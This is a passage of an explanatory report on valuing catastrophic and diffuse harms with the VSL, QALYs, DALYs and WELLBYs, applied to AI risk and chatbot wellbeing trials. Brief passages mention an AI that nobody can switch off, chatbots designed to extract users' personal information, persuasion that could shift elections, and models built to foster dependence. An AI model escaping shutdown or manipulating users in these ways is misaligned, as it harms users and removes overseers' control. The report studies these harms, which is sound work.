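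Suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Judged separately, both projects are worthwhile, because society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent either catastrophe. But after paying to prevent one, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% cost. It should therefore prevent only one. With three catastrophes, it can even be best to prevent the two less serious ones and not the most serious.

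Those catastrophes leave survivors poorer. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) uses the VSL to include deaths, and finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10% or more of yearly consumption. A government could not simply add that figure to others for AI and nuclear war, because each threat changes the value of preventing the others. A second threat to consumption makes preventing the first more valuable, because poorer people need the money more. A second threat of extinction has the opposite effect, because the people saved from the first may die anyway.

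### Large risks that everyone shares

At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, about 700 times the world's yearly GDP. People could not pay that much to prevent extinction, so the figure cannot measure what they would pay. As the risk grows, the amount people can afford to pay to remove it falls behind the number of expected deaths multiplied by $10 million.

Jones's earlier paper gives a way to calculate this gap. With a γ of 2, the wellbeing of someone who consumes c times as much as the average American is 7 − 1/c, and death counts as zero. The next table uses this formula to compare the most an average American would give up to remove a risk of immediate death with the least they would accept for taking it on. Both amounts are shares of their consumption for the rest of their life.

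| Risk of death | Simple multiplication | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 15% | 90% | 47% | No amount is enough |

For a 1% risk the three figures almost agree, so economists who study small risks can use one VSL for both payment and compensation. At 10%, the high input, the least people would accept to bear the risk is more than five times the most they would pay to avoid it. People can't pay more than they have, but each extra dollar compensates them less as they get richer, and above a risk of one in seven no sum is enough. For Howard's black pill, no sum was enough once the risk reached 10.3%.

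The choice between the two columns depends on whether developers have a right to build dangerous AI or the public has a right not to face the danger. In the first case, the public must pay developers to stop, and can offer no more than it owns. In the second, developers must pay for the public's consent, which people may refuse to give at any price. Cost-benefit analysis usually starts from what people would pay to avoid a risk, so it implicitly favours the developers.

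The value of a statistical life is also hard to apply to extinction because everyone shares the risk. A miner who takes a dangerous job knows that if he dies, his family will probably survive and may receive his insurance. In an extinction his family would die too, and a person might pay much more to prevent that than to prevent only their own death. Economists also defend projects that harm some people on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers. That argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

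*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead uses two other methods, which put the cost of extinction between $487 trillion and $600 trillion. One counts the world's total wealth, and the other values each life at $50,000. These totals are easier to compare with the cost of other disasters, but the wealth method leaves out the value of the lives lost, and $50,000 is a tiny fraction of the value of a life found in wage studies and surveys.

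### Fat tails

Notes from a talk that Jones gave to Markus Academy (2023) compare AI with climate change because both have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but much less rare than in a bell curve. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails could make the expected loss from climate change unlimited. Scientists have little data on extreme warming, so they are unsure both how bad it will be and how widely the possible outcomes spread, and uncertainty about the spread fattens the tail.

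Under the 7 − 1/c formula, the expected loss can be unlimited. If consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, wellbeing drops by 9 units, and if it falls to a hundredth, wellbeing drops by 99. Suppose the first collapse has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the second 1 in 10,000, and so on without end, with each collapse leaving a tenth as much consumption as the one before and being a tenth as likely. Each then adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each collapse were instead a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be only about 0.01.

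William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the result needs special assumptions. The tail must be fat enough, and the harm must grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that valued harm this way would give up almost everything to remove a vanishingly small chance of total ruin, which no society does. He also noted that people can learn and change course before the worst happens, though this objection is stronger for slow warming than for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

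Weitzman made the sum finite by capping the harm with something like a VSL for civilisation as a whole, and found that the answer depended heavily on the cap. In Jones's models, the value of being alive caps the harm, so extinction is a large but finite loss of 6 units for the average American. The same formula has the odd consequence that a collapse to a hundredth of today's consumption, a loss of 99 units, is far worse than extinction.

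### Rich and poor countries

The formula implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, a seventh of what the average American consumes. Several billion people live on less than that and want to keep living. A function fitted to Americans therefore cannot be used to price a risk to the whole world.

National VSLs avoid this absurdity but value lives very unequally. The OECD's averages are about $1 million for poorer countries and $8 million for rich ones. Applied to everyone alive, they put the loss from extinction at about $18 quadrillion. People in rich countries, a sixth of humanity, would account for more than 60% of that loss, even though everyone would die.

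The choice of whose lives to count matters just as much. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* estimates the value of reducing risk using forecasts from a 2022 tournament and a VSL of $7 million. A 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth $8.4 billion if only American lives count, and $217 billion if every life counts at the American value. According to the post, its calculations are unchecked, but the gap between the two figures reflects how many people live outside the United States. Both figures use the forecasts of skilled generalists, who gave such a catastrophe a 0.73% chance. Using the 5% chance given by the tournament's experts would make both figures about seven times larger.

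People in poor countries might also accept more danger from AI in return for growth. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* quotes Jones's explanation that an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person. But a national VSL does not guarantee that people in these countries would receive the growth.

### People not yet born

Jones's main results give no weight to future generations. When he adds one generation the size of today's population, the baseline rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. With the units matched, the baseline rises from zero to about 5%.

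Including everyone who might ever live has a far larger effect. At $10 million each, Kent's estimate of 10¹⁷ future people comes to $10²⁴. Lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would be worth $100 trillion, nearly a year of the whole world's output. But if officials discount future lives at 3% a year, as they often do with other benefits, those 10¹⁷ people count as only about 3.3 billion, fewer than are alive now. Discounting reduces the total by a factor of about 30 million, far more than any dispute about wages or surveys would change it.

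A low discount rate can favour either caution or risk-taking, depending on the benefits AI brings. In Jones's earlier model, giving the distant future nearly full weight reduces the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer.

Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not base policy on the value of these future lives, because doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. They would count future lives only to the extent that living citizens are willing to pay to protect them. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, enough to build large refuges where a few survivors could rebuild.

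## QALYs, DALYs and WELLBYs

Replacing a worn-out hip rarely saves a life, so the operation would be worth almost nothing if economists valued only statistical lives. Health services spend much of their money on treatments like this, and have to compare them with cancer drugs that add a few months of life. To do this, economists combine the length of life with its quality. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measure quality by health, while the newer wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) uses people's satisfaction with their lives.

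### Weighting a year of life

One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer time in worse health. An analyst multiplies each year by a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. A drug that raises someone's weight from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years produces 5 × 0.2 = 1 QALY. A drug that adds two years of life at a weight of 0.5 also produces 1 QALY.

Economists find the weights by asking people what they would give up for better health. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks the respondent to imagine living for 10 years with a condition, such as back pain that stops them from working, and then dying. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be just as good. Someone who answers seven would give up three years of life to escape the pain, so the weight is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

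In a standard gamble, the respondent can keep the back pain or take an imaginary treatment that either cures it or kills at once. The interviewer varies the odds until the respondent can't decide. If that happens at an 85% chance of a cure, the weight is:

(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 0) = 0.85

The same person might well give both answers. Most people dislike gambling with their lives, which raises the weight from a standard gamble. A time trade-off lowers the weight, because the years they give up are the last of the ten, which may matter less to them than the next few. Neither answer is a mistake, but curing the back pain gains 0.3 QALYs a year by the time trade-off and 0.15 by the standard gamble.

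Some conditions seem worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer adds 10 healthy years before the 10 years with the condition. A respondent who considers all 20 years as good as five healthy years followed by death gives the condition a weight of (5 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.5.

Interviewers can't ask about every condition, so researchers describe health with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 3,125 combinations. In *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) had 996 people in England each complete ten time trade-offs and seven simpler choices between two conditions, then used a statistical model to estimate values for the other combinations. About 5% of the combinations were valued as worse than being dead, compared with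 over a third in the weights then in official use, which came from interviews in the 1990s.

### NICE and its threshold

Much of the QALY's influence comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which the British government set up in 1999 to advise the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to pay for. NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it gains. A drug that costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and gains 0.4 more QALYs costs £30,000 per extra QALY.

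For 26 years, NICE's standard threshold was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 it announced that the government had decided to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes this as the first formal increase since NICE began. The new range took effect in April 2026. NICE expects the change to add three to five medicines a year to the about 70 it already recommends. A treatment for an ultra-rare disease may cost £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

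NICE sets its threshold below what a QALY is worth to the person who gains it, because the NHS has a limited budget and money spent on a new drug is not available for other patients. HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, puts that worth at about £70,000 in 2019 prices, based on surveys of what people would pay to reduce risks to life. In 2015 Karl Claxton and other economists at the University of York estimated that the NHS gained a QALY for about every £13,000 it spent on existing services. If that is still roughly right, for each QALY gained from a drug at the top of the new range, other patients lose more than two. NICE replies that in a tax-funded health service the government should decide how much to spend on health. That is reasonable, but raising the threshold does not by itself increase the budget.

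### The value of a disabled person's life

The most serious objection to the QALY is that it undervalues the lives of disabled people. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports an average weight of 0.686 for adults with a long-term illness that limits their activities, and 0.956 for other adults. At those weights, extending life by ten years gains 6.9 QALYs for someone in the first group and 9.6 for someone in the second. The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987, because people who have had the bad luck to become ill are then also given lower priority for life-saving treatment.

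Defenders reply that the same arithmetic favours disabled people when a treatment improves health, because they have more to gain. NICE also compares treatments, not patients, so it doesn't rank a disabled person below anyone else who needs the same drug. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs from treatments for the most severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. These are good answers for most drugs, but weaker for a medicine that prolongs life with muscular dystrophy without reducing the disability. Each year the medicine adds counts for less, so NICE will accept only a lower price.

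American lawmakers have found the charge more convincing. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Oregon had drawn partly on a telephone survey about quality of life, and officials thought the answers reflected prejudice against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare, the scheme for older and disabled people, to use cost per QALY as a threshold for what it covers or pays. The ban also applies to any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability. A 2022 law placed a related limit on the evidence Medicare may use when it negotiates drug prices. In 2024 a federal rule barred organisations that receive federal health money from using such measures to deny treatment.

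Private bodies can still publish QALYs. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a Boston non-profit that assesses drug prices, does so, but since 2018 it has added an "equal value" figure that gives the same weight to every year of life a drug adds, whoever the patient is. However, a drug that adds ten healthy years scores no better on this figure than one that adds ten painful years, although patients would care about the difference.

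### Whose preferences

The weights come from members of the public, most of whom have never had the conditions they are judging. The usual justification is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might fall ill. But people with a disability tend to rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, partly because they have adapted to it.

Using patients' own answers would have mixed effects for disabled people, because a higher weight for a condition increases the QALYs gained by keeping people with it alive but reduces the QALYs gained by curing them. Suppose the public gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.6 and wheelchair users give it 0.8. With the users' weight, extending a user's life by ten years would gain 8 QALYs instead of 6, but a treatment that let the user walk again would gain only 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.4.

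NICE's latest change of weights had a similar effect, although the weights still come from the public. On 27 August 2026 it adopted a new set, based on interviews with 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom, that runs from −0.567 to 1. When Cheng and colleagues scored answers from a 2017 health survey, the average was 0.833 with NICE's previous method and 0.891 with the new weights. An extra year in average health now counts for 7% more than before, and the gap between average and full health is about a third smaller.

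*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that life-extending treatments now tend to look like better value, while treatments that only improve quality of life tend to look worse. Lamb's organisation, the trade body for British drug companies, examined 71 past appraisals and warned that some patients could lose access to medicines. Its members have a financial interest, but the direction of the effect follows from the arithmetic. NICE argues that people's views of health have probably changed since the 1990s and that interview methods have improved. Both points seem right, though as Cheng and colleagues note, no external standard could show which set of weights is more accurate.

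### DALYs and the Global Burden of Disease

QALYs are something to gain, while DALYs are something to avoid. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost, either to early death or to disability:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Researchers calculate the years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by the years that people of that age could still expect to live. They calculate the years lived with disability by multiplying the number of people with a condition by how long it lasts and by a disability weight. This weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death, the reverse of a QALY weight.

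Suppose an infection kills ten people at age 40 and blinds 100 others for 30 years each. A standard life table gives a 40-year-old about 47 more years, so the deaths account for 10 × 47 = 470 DALYs. With a weight of 0.19 for blindness, the blindness adds 100 × 30 × 0.19 = 570. The total is 1,040 DALYs, more than half of them from blindness. The life table is the same for every country, so a death at 40 counts equally in Chad and in Japan.

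Christopher Murray, a physician and health economist, and Alan Lopez, an epidemiologist, developed the DALY for the first Global Burden of Disease study. The World Bank published early results in its *World Development Report 1993* and used DALYs to compare health programmes in poor countries by the amount of healthy life gained per dollar. Fuller results in 1996 ranked depression as the fourth-largest cause of lost health worldwide, although it is rarely recorded as a cause of death. The University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation now leads the study.

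A panel of health professionals set the disability weights for the 1996 results. One of their tasks was to decide how many blind people would each have to gain a year of life to equal the benefit of 1,000 healthy people each gaining a year. Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord objected in 1999 that the task pushed the panel into treating disabled people's lives as less valuable.

The 2010 study used a less loaded question. Joshua Salomon and his colleagues surveyed about 30,000 people, in five countries and online. They described two people in plain words, for example one who is blind and one with constant back pain, and asked which was healthier. An even split suggests that the two conditions are about equally bad, and a lopsided split suggests that one is much worse. In the kind of statistical model they used, an 84 to 16 split puts two conditions one unit apart on a common scale. With enough comparisons,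 the model can place all 220 conditions on that scale.

The line had no fixed ends because nobody had compared the conditions with death. Some of the online respondents therefore also chose between two health programmes, one that prevented 1,000 rapid deaths and one that prevented a larger number of cases of a lifelong illness. If people think preventing 5,000 cases is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 1,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.2.

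Asking people who is healthier, rather than whose life is worth more, answers part of the objection. But the results depend heavily on wording. Complete deafness had a weight of 0.033 in the 2010 study and 0.215 in the next round, after the researchers rewrote the description they showed to the public.

### Discounting and age weights

The early DALY gave extra weight to years lived in young adulthood. For a year lived at age x the weight was:

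0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

The age weight is about 1.5 at age 25 and 0.7 at ages 5 and 70. Murray gave more weight to the middle years because children and old people depend on adults of those ages. Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson replied in 1997 that an illness is just as bad for a person nobody depends on. They argued that the same logic could justify giving more weight to the health of high earners.

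The study also discounted future years at 3% a year, which cut the loss from a newborn girl's death from 82.5 years to about 30. The argument for discounting is that money grows when invested, so if a life saved later counted as much as a life saved now, a health ministry could always do more good by investing its budget and treating more people next year, and it would never treat anyone. This is a reasonable argument about when to spend, but it doesn't make a baby's death a smaller loss. The 2010 study dropped both adjustments and left analysts comparing programmes to apply their own discount rate. NICE normally discounts QALYs at 3.5% a year.

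### Counting satisfaction with life

The WELLBY is based on a survey question that Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked since 2011: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" People answer from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". One WELLBY is a change of one point on this scale for one person for one year. The diffuse test harm is a loss of 5 million WELLBYs.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, published in 2021, made the WELLBY an official measure. The Treasury notes that wellbeing studies assume the steps on the life satisfaction scale are even, so that moving from 3 to 4 is worth as much as moving from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. Under these assumptions, raising one person's score by two points for a year is as good as raising 20 people's scores by a tenth of a point for a year.

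The WELLBY can cover losses that the EQ-5D largely misses, such as loneliness or a noisy street. It also relies on what people report after an event, not on their predictions. In one of the Treasury's examples, a water company compared the satisfaction of customers whose homes had flooded with that of other customers. At the WELLBY price, sewage inside the house cost £145,220 per property. When the company asked customers how much they valued reducing the risk of such a flood, their answers implied a figure of £101,500. Part of the gap may be because this question was hypothetical.

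### Where £13,000 came from

The Treasury recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the QALY. People without health problems rate their lives at about 8, and the Treasury assumed that a life as bad as death would rate 1. A year in full health is then worth seven points:

£70,158 ÷ (8 − 1) = £10,023

The upper figure comes from the effect of income on satisfaction. One study found that satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each one-unit rise in the natural logarithm of income, so that doubling someone's income adds about 1.4 points. Dividing average earnings by this number gives the price of a point:

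£30,673 ÷ 1.96 = £15,649

The central value of £13,000 is the rounded midpoint of the range, and both ends of that range are open to question. In a small British survey, people put the point where life is no better than death at about 2, not 1, which would raise the lower figure to £11,700. The effect of income is far more uncertain. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) describes 0.35 to 0.5 as the most robust estimate of the long-run effect, citing research on lottery winners. With 0.35, a WELLBY would be worth around £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a whole year of life. The £13,000 therefore depends as much on the Treasury's wish to be consistent with the values it already used as on evidence about satisfaction. The Treasury admitted that the figure might be conservative.

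The Treasury has not revised its £13,000 value for a WELLBY. *The Green Book* (2026), the new edition of the Treasury's manual for judging public spending, keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the 2021 guidance for its value. When an MP asked the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June whether she planned to update that guidance, she announced no change, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). Officials are supposed to adjust the £13,000 for inflation and growth in income per person, which brings it to roughly £16,000 or £17,000 today.

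They also discount future WELLBYs at 1.5% a year for the first 30 years, instead of the standard 3.5%. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* explains that the standard rate includes an allowance for people becoming richer. An extra pound matters less to a richer person, but the Treasury assumes that a point of satisfaction always matters equally. After 20 years, a WELLBY keeps 74% of its value, compared with 50% at the standard rate.

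### Whether people use the scale alike

Two people who are equally satisfied with their lives may give different scores. If some people are consistently more generous with their scores, researchers can get around this by following the same people over time. Uneven steps between scores are a harder problem, as the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019. Suppose everyone in one town answers 5, while in another town half answer 4 and half answer 7. The second town has the higher average, 5.5. But if the step from 4 to 5 matters more to people than the two steps from 5 to 7, the first town is better off. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which town is better off.

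Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald gave a partial reply in 2022. They found that people who reported low satisfaction were more likely to later leave their jobs, partners and neighbourhoods, and that this likelihood changed fairly evenly with each step of the scale. The finding is good evidence that the steps are roughly even on average, but weaker evidence that a given score means the same to two particular people.

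Adaptation also makes life satisfaction scores hard to interpret. Someone who loses a leg and later returns to a score of 7 may have truly recovered, which would mean the public's QALY weights exaggerate the harm. But if the person calls their life a 7 because they now expect less from it, the WELLBY misses some of the harm. People do not adapt to everything. HM Treasury cites evidence that unemployed people stay dissatisfied for as long as they are out of work. It is also less confident in estimates for small changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema.

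### One death at age 40

Converting a death into WELLBYs requires knowing how satisfied the person would have been and what score is as bad as being dead. The table assumes a British person dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived another 42 years. The QALY row uses the new English averages for each age group. The DALY row uses the longer standard life expectancy and counts every lost year as a year in full health. The WELLBY row assumes a satisfaction of 7.5 and sets the score for death at 1, as the Treasury does. If that score were 2, the death would count as 15% fewer WELLBYs.

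At the Treasury's 2019 prices, the discounted QALYs are worth £1.9 million and the discounted WELLBYs £2.6 million. Officials could therefore value the same death about 40% higher in WELLBYs than in QALYs.

| Unit | Calculation | Total | Discounted at 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALY | 42 years, at weights that fall from 0.91 to 0.81 with age | 36 | 27 |
| DALY | 47 years × 1 | 47 | 34 |
| WELLBY | 42 years × (7.5 − 1) points | 273 | 203 |

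## Counting small AI harms spread over many people

The diffuse test harm was zero in expected deaths, micromorts and statistical lives, but it is large in WELLBYs. If 100 million chatbot users each lose 0.05 points of life satisfaction for a year, they lose 5 million WELLBYs in total. At HM Treasury's price of £13,000 per WELLBY, that is £65 billion, or £650 a user. CEP, an economics research centre at the London School of Economics, gives the price as £15,920 in 2024 money, which raises the total to about £80 billion.

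The same loss could be about 714,000 QALYs or zero, depending on the method. The Treasury treats a year in full health as worth seven points of satisfaction, so 5 million points convert to about 714,000 QALYs. But the EQ-5D health questionnaire would probably show no change in the users, because people who are very slightly less content can still walk, wash and work. The DALY total would also be zero, unless some users developed a condition with a disability weight.

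All these totals depend on the 0.05, which is invented. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Effect on 100 million users for a year | WELLBYs | Value at £13,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses 0.05 points | −5 million | −£65 billion |
| No effect | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone gains 0.02 points | +2 million | +£26 billion |
| Only 1% of users lose 0.05 points | −50,000 | −£650 million |
| 1% lose a full point and the rest gain 0.02 | +980,000 | +£12.7 billion |

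In the last row, a million people lose about as much as they might from becoming unemployed, yet the total is a gain.

### What the chatbot trials can detect

Researchers usually report effects on wellbeing in standard deviations. One standard deviation of life satisfaction is roughly two points in British surveys, so 0.05 points is about 0.025 standard deviations. A trial with two equal groups would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, or perhaps half as many if it adjusted for how satisfied people were at the start. The chatbot trials described here had between about 300 and 3,500 participants.

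The best-known trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent more time using it ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers randomised only the topic and whether people spoke or typed, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more as a result. The first version of the paper reported small differences between the randomised groups after adjusting for time spent, while a summary of the trial lists no main effects.

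Loneliness fell slightly overall, but everyone in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so nobody can tell whether the chatbot or the time of year was responsible. The trial also didn't measure life satisfaction. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists scales from 1 to 4 for loneliness and from 1 to 5 for dependence and problematic use. To convert those results to WELLBYs, an analyst would have to assume how much life satisfaction falls with each extra point of loneliness. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered a trial with a comparison group, in which some people have daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days and others carry on as usual.

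*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in Britain. The researchers adjusted a model's internals to make it friendlier or colder, and 2,028 people talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation. Users of the friendly and cold versions ended up about the same on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

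That result is fairly precise for a trial, but the uncertainty becomes large when multiplied by 100 million. If the measure moved in line with life satisfaction and the effect lasted a year, the interval would run from a loss of 10 million WELLBYs to a gain of 10 million. The test harm is half the size of that loss, so it falls within the interval.

The trial did find one difference. People who discussed their feelings finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics, which is 12 million WELLBYs by the same conversion. This may be a missed benefit rather than a harm. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed their feelings had hardly changed and those who discussed politics had improved, although the researchers did not assign people to these two studies at random.

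In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem said they followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, they were no better or worse off than people who had chatted with it about hobbies. About 6% to 8% had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the share was similar in the hobby group, so the advice was probably not the cause.

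The result can depend on what the chatbot replaces. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students. Those who texted another student every day became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Those who used a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. So using the chatbot would count as a harm if it replaced texting with another student, but not if it replaced the journal.

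Other studies have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which AI companions relieved loneliness for up to a week, and a six-week study in which students given a companion designed for wellbeing did better than students without it.

### Surveys, social media and lost jobs

Surveys can follow people for longer than most trials, but they make cause and effect harder to separate. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily engaged tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. However, the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn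 from their friends first and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also dropped out.

In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used three waves of an American survey to imitate a randomised trial. They compared people who used AI several times a week with otherwise similar people and found no link with later depression, but could not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

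The evidence on social media is stronger because researchers have paid people to stop using it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run before the 2020 American election. They involved about 35,000 people, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025). People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.04, which Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) considered too weak to support the headlines.

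The Facebook effect is equivalent to roughly 0.12 points of life satisfaction, more than twice the test harm of 0.05 points. A popular technology could therefore plausibly cause a loss as large as the test harm, though this is no evidence that chatbots do. People may also have gained more than usual from leaving Facebook because they left just before a bitter election.

Job losses would be easier to see. Estimates of how much life satisfaction people lose when they become unemployed vary, but they are typically between half a point and one point. If AI put a million people out of work for a year and each lost 0.7 points, the total would be 700,000 WELLBYs, or £9.1 billion. About 7 million people would have to lose that much to equal the test harm. The unit is useful for comparisons like this. What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* recommends a list of estimated effects on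 life satisfaction so that officials can compare very different options. It would be hard to estimate how many of the million would have kept their jobs without AI, and how many other people found work because of it.

### A price for cyberbullying

There does not seem to be an official estimate of AI's harm to users in QALYs, DALYs or WELLBYs, but there is one for some online harms. In the UK government's *Online Safety Act enactment impact assessment*, officials assumed that a child who becomes depressed after cyberbullying loses 14.5% of a healthy year's quality for two months. They valued a healthy year at £71,385:

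0.145 × 0.167 × £71,385 ≈ £1,728

In a survey by an anti-bullying charity, 37% of victims later suffered from depression, so the average cost is £640 a victim. With about 912,000 victims aged 10 to 15 each year, the total is £5.6 billion over ten years.

The 14.5% is a disability weight from the Global Burden of Disease, so officials combined a DALY weight with a QALY price, which is a small inconsistency. More importantly, they attributed all of the victims' depression to the bullying. If 15% of these children would have become depressed anyway, bullying would account for only 22 of the 37 percentage points, and the cost per victim would fall to about £380.

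### Depression and the limits of attribution

A similar calculation for chatbots might start with 100 million users, of whom 5% have a depressive episode in a normal year. Suppose chatbots raise that number by 1%, from 5 million to 5.05 million. With the disability weight and duration that the British government used for cyberbullying, the extra cases amount to:

50,000 × 0.145 × 0.167 ≈ 1,200 DALYs

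That is as much healthy life as about 26 people lose by dying at 40. The multiplication is easy. The 1% is the problem.

No doctor could pick out the 50,000 extra cases, because they would look like the other 5 million. Epidemiologists often face this problem and deal with it by comparing groups. But to detect a rise from 5% to 5.05%, a trial would need about 3 million people in each group. Health records might cover that many people, but people who are already depressed may be more likely to use chatbots. Even a slightly higher rate of use among them would produce the same 1% difference without the chatbots harming anyone.

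A single case can also have more than one cause. Suppose all 50,000 people became depressed after losing their jobs and then spending their evenings with a chatbot instead of friends, and that neither change alone would have made them depressed. Researchers studying unemployment could correctly attribute every case to lost jobs, and researchers studying AI could correctly attribute the same cases to chatbots. A government that added the two totals would count 100,000 cases.

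Chatbots also change over time. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user, and the scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. By the time a study has followed users for several years, few people will still use the chatbots whose effects it measured. People who never use a chatbot may also be affected, if their friends call less often, but the study would put them in the comparison group as if they were unaffected.

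### Harms outside the total

A WELLBY total would miss some harms even if attribution were perfect. Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects 1,000 qualified applicants from one ethnic group, and 1,000 equally qualified people get the jobs instead. If the second group gains as much satisfaction as the first loses, the losses and gains sum to zero WELLBYs. An analyst could report each group's result separately, but would need a view about fairness to say what was wrong.

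Losses of privacy may not affect anyone's satisfaction. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes research in which chatbots designed to extract personal information got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more of it. Someone who never learns that this happened remains as satisfied as before. If a criminal uses the information years later, the victim's distress would count, but probably as harm from fraud rather than from chatbots.

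It is even less clear how to count damage to elections. A survey by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. The effect may have been good. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, found that people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves. But chatbots can also persuade people, which the institute has tested in experiments with over 76,000 participants, described in *How do AI models persuade?* If a biased chatbot changed the result of an election, the winning party's supporters might well report being happier. A WELLBY total would then include their happiness but not the damage to democracy.

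People may also adapt to worse conditions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendly chatbot improved users' mood at first, but the effect faded over the month, while users grew sadder about parting from it. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who used the friendly version instead of the cold one, one more developed this pattern. Among 100 million users, that would be more than 4 million additional people. But the pattern is not a medical diagnosis, so it has no disability weight. Life ratings may miss the harm too, because people who get used to seeing less of their friends may go on rating their lives at 7.

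Children are a further gap, because there is no settled WELLBY for them. Isaac Parkes, a researcher at CEP, has proposed one.

### Whether a partial count is better than none

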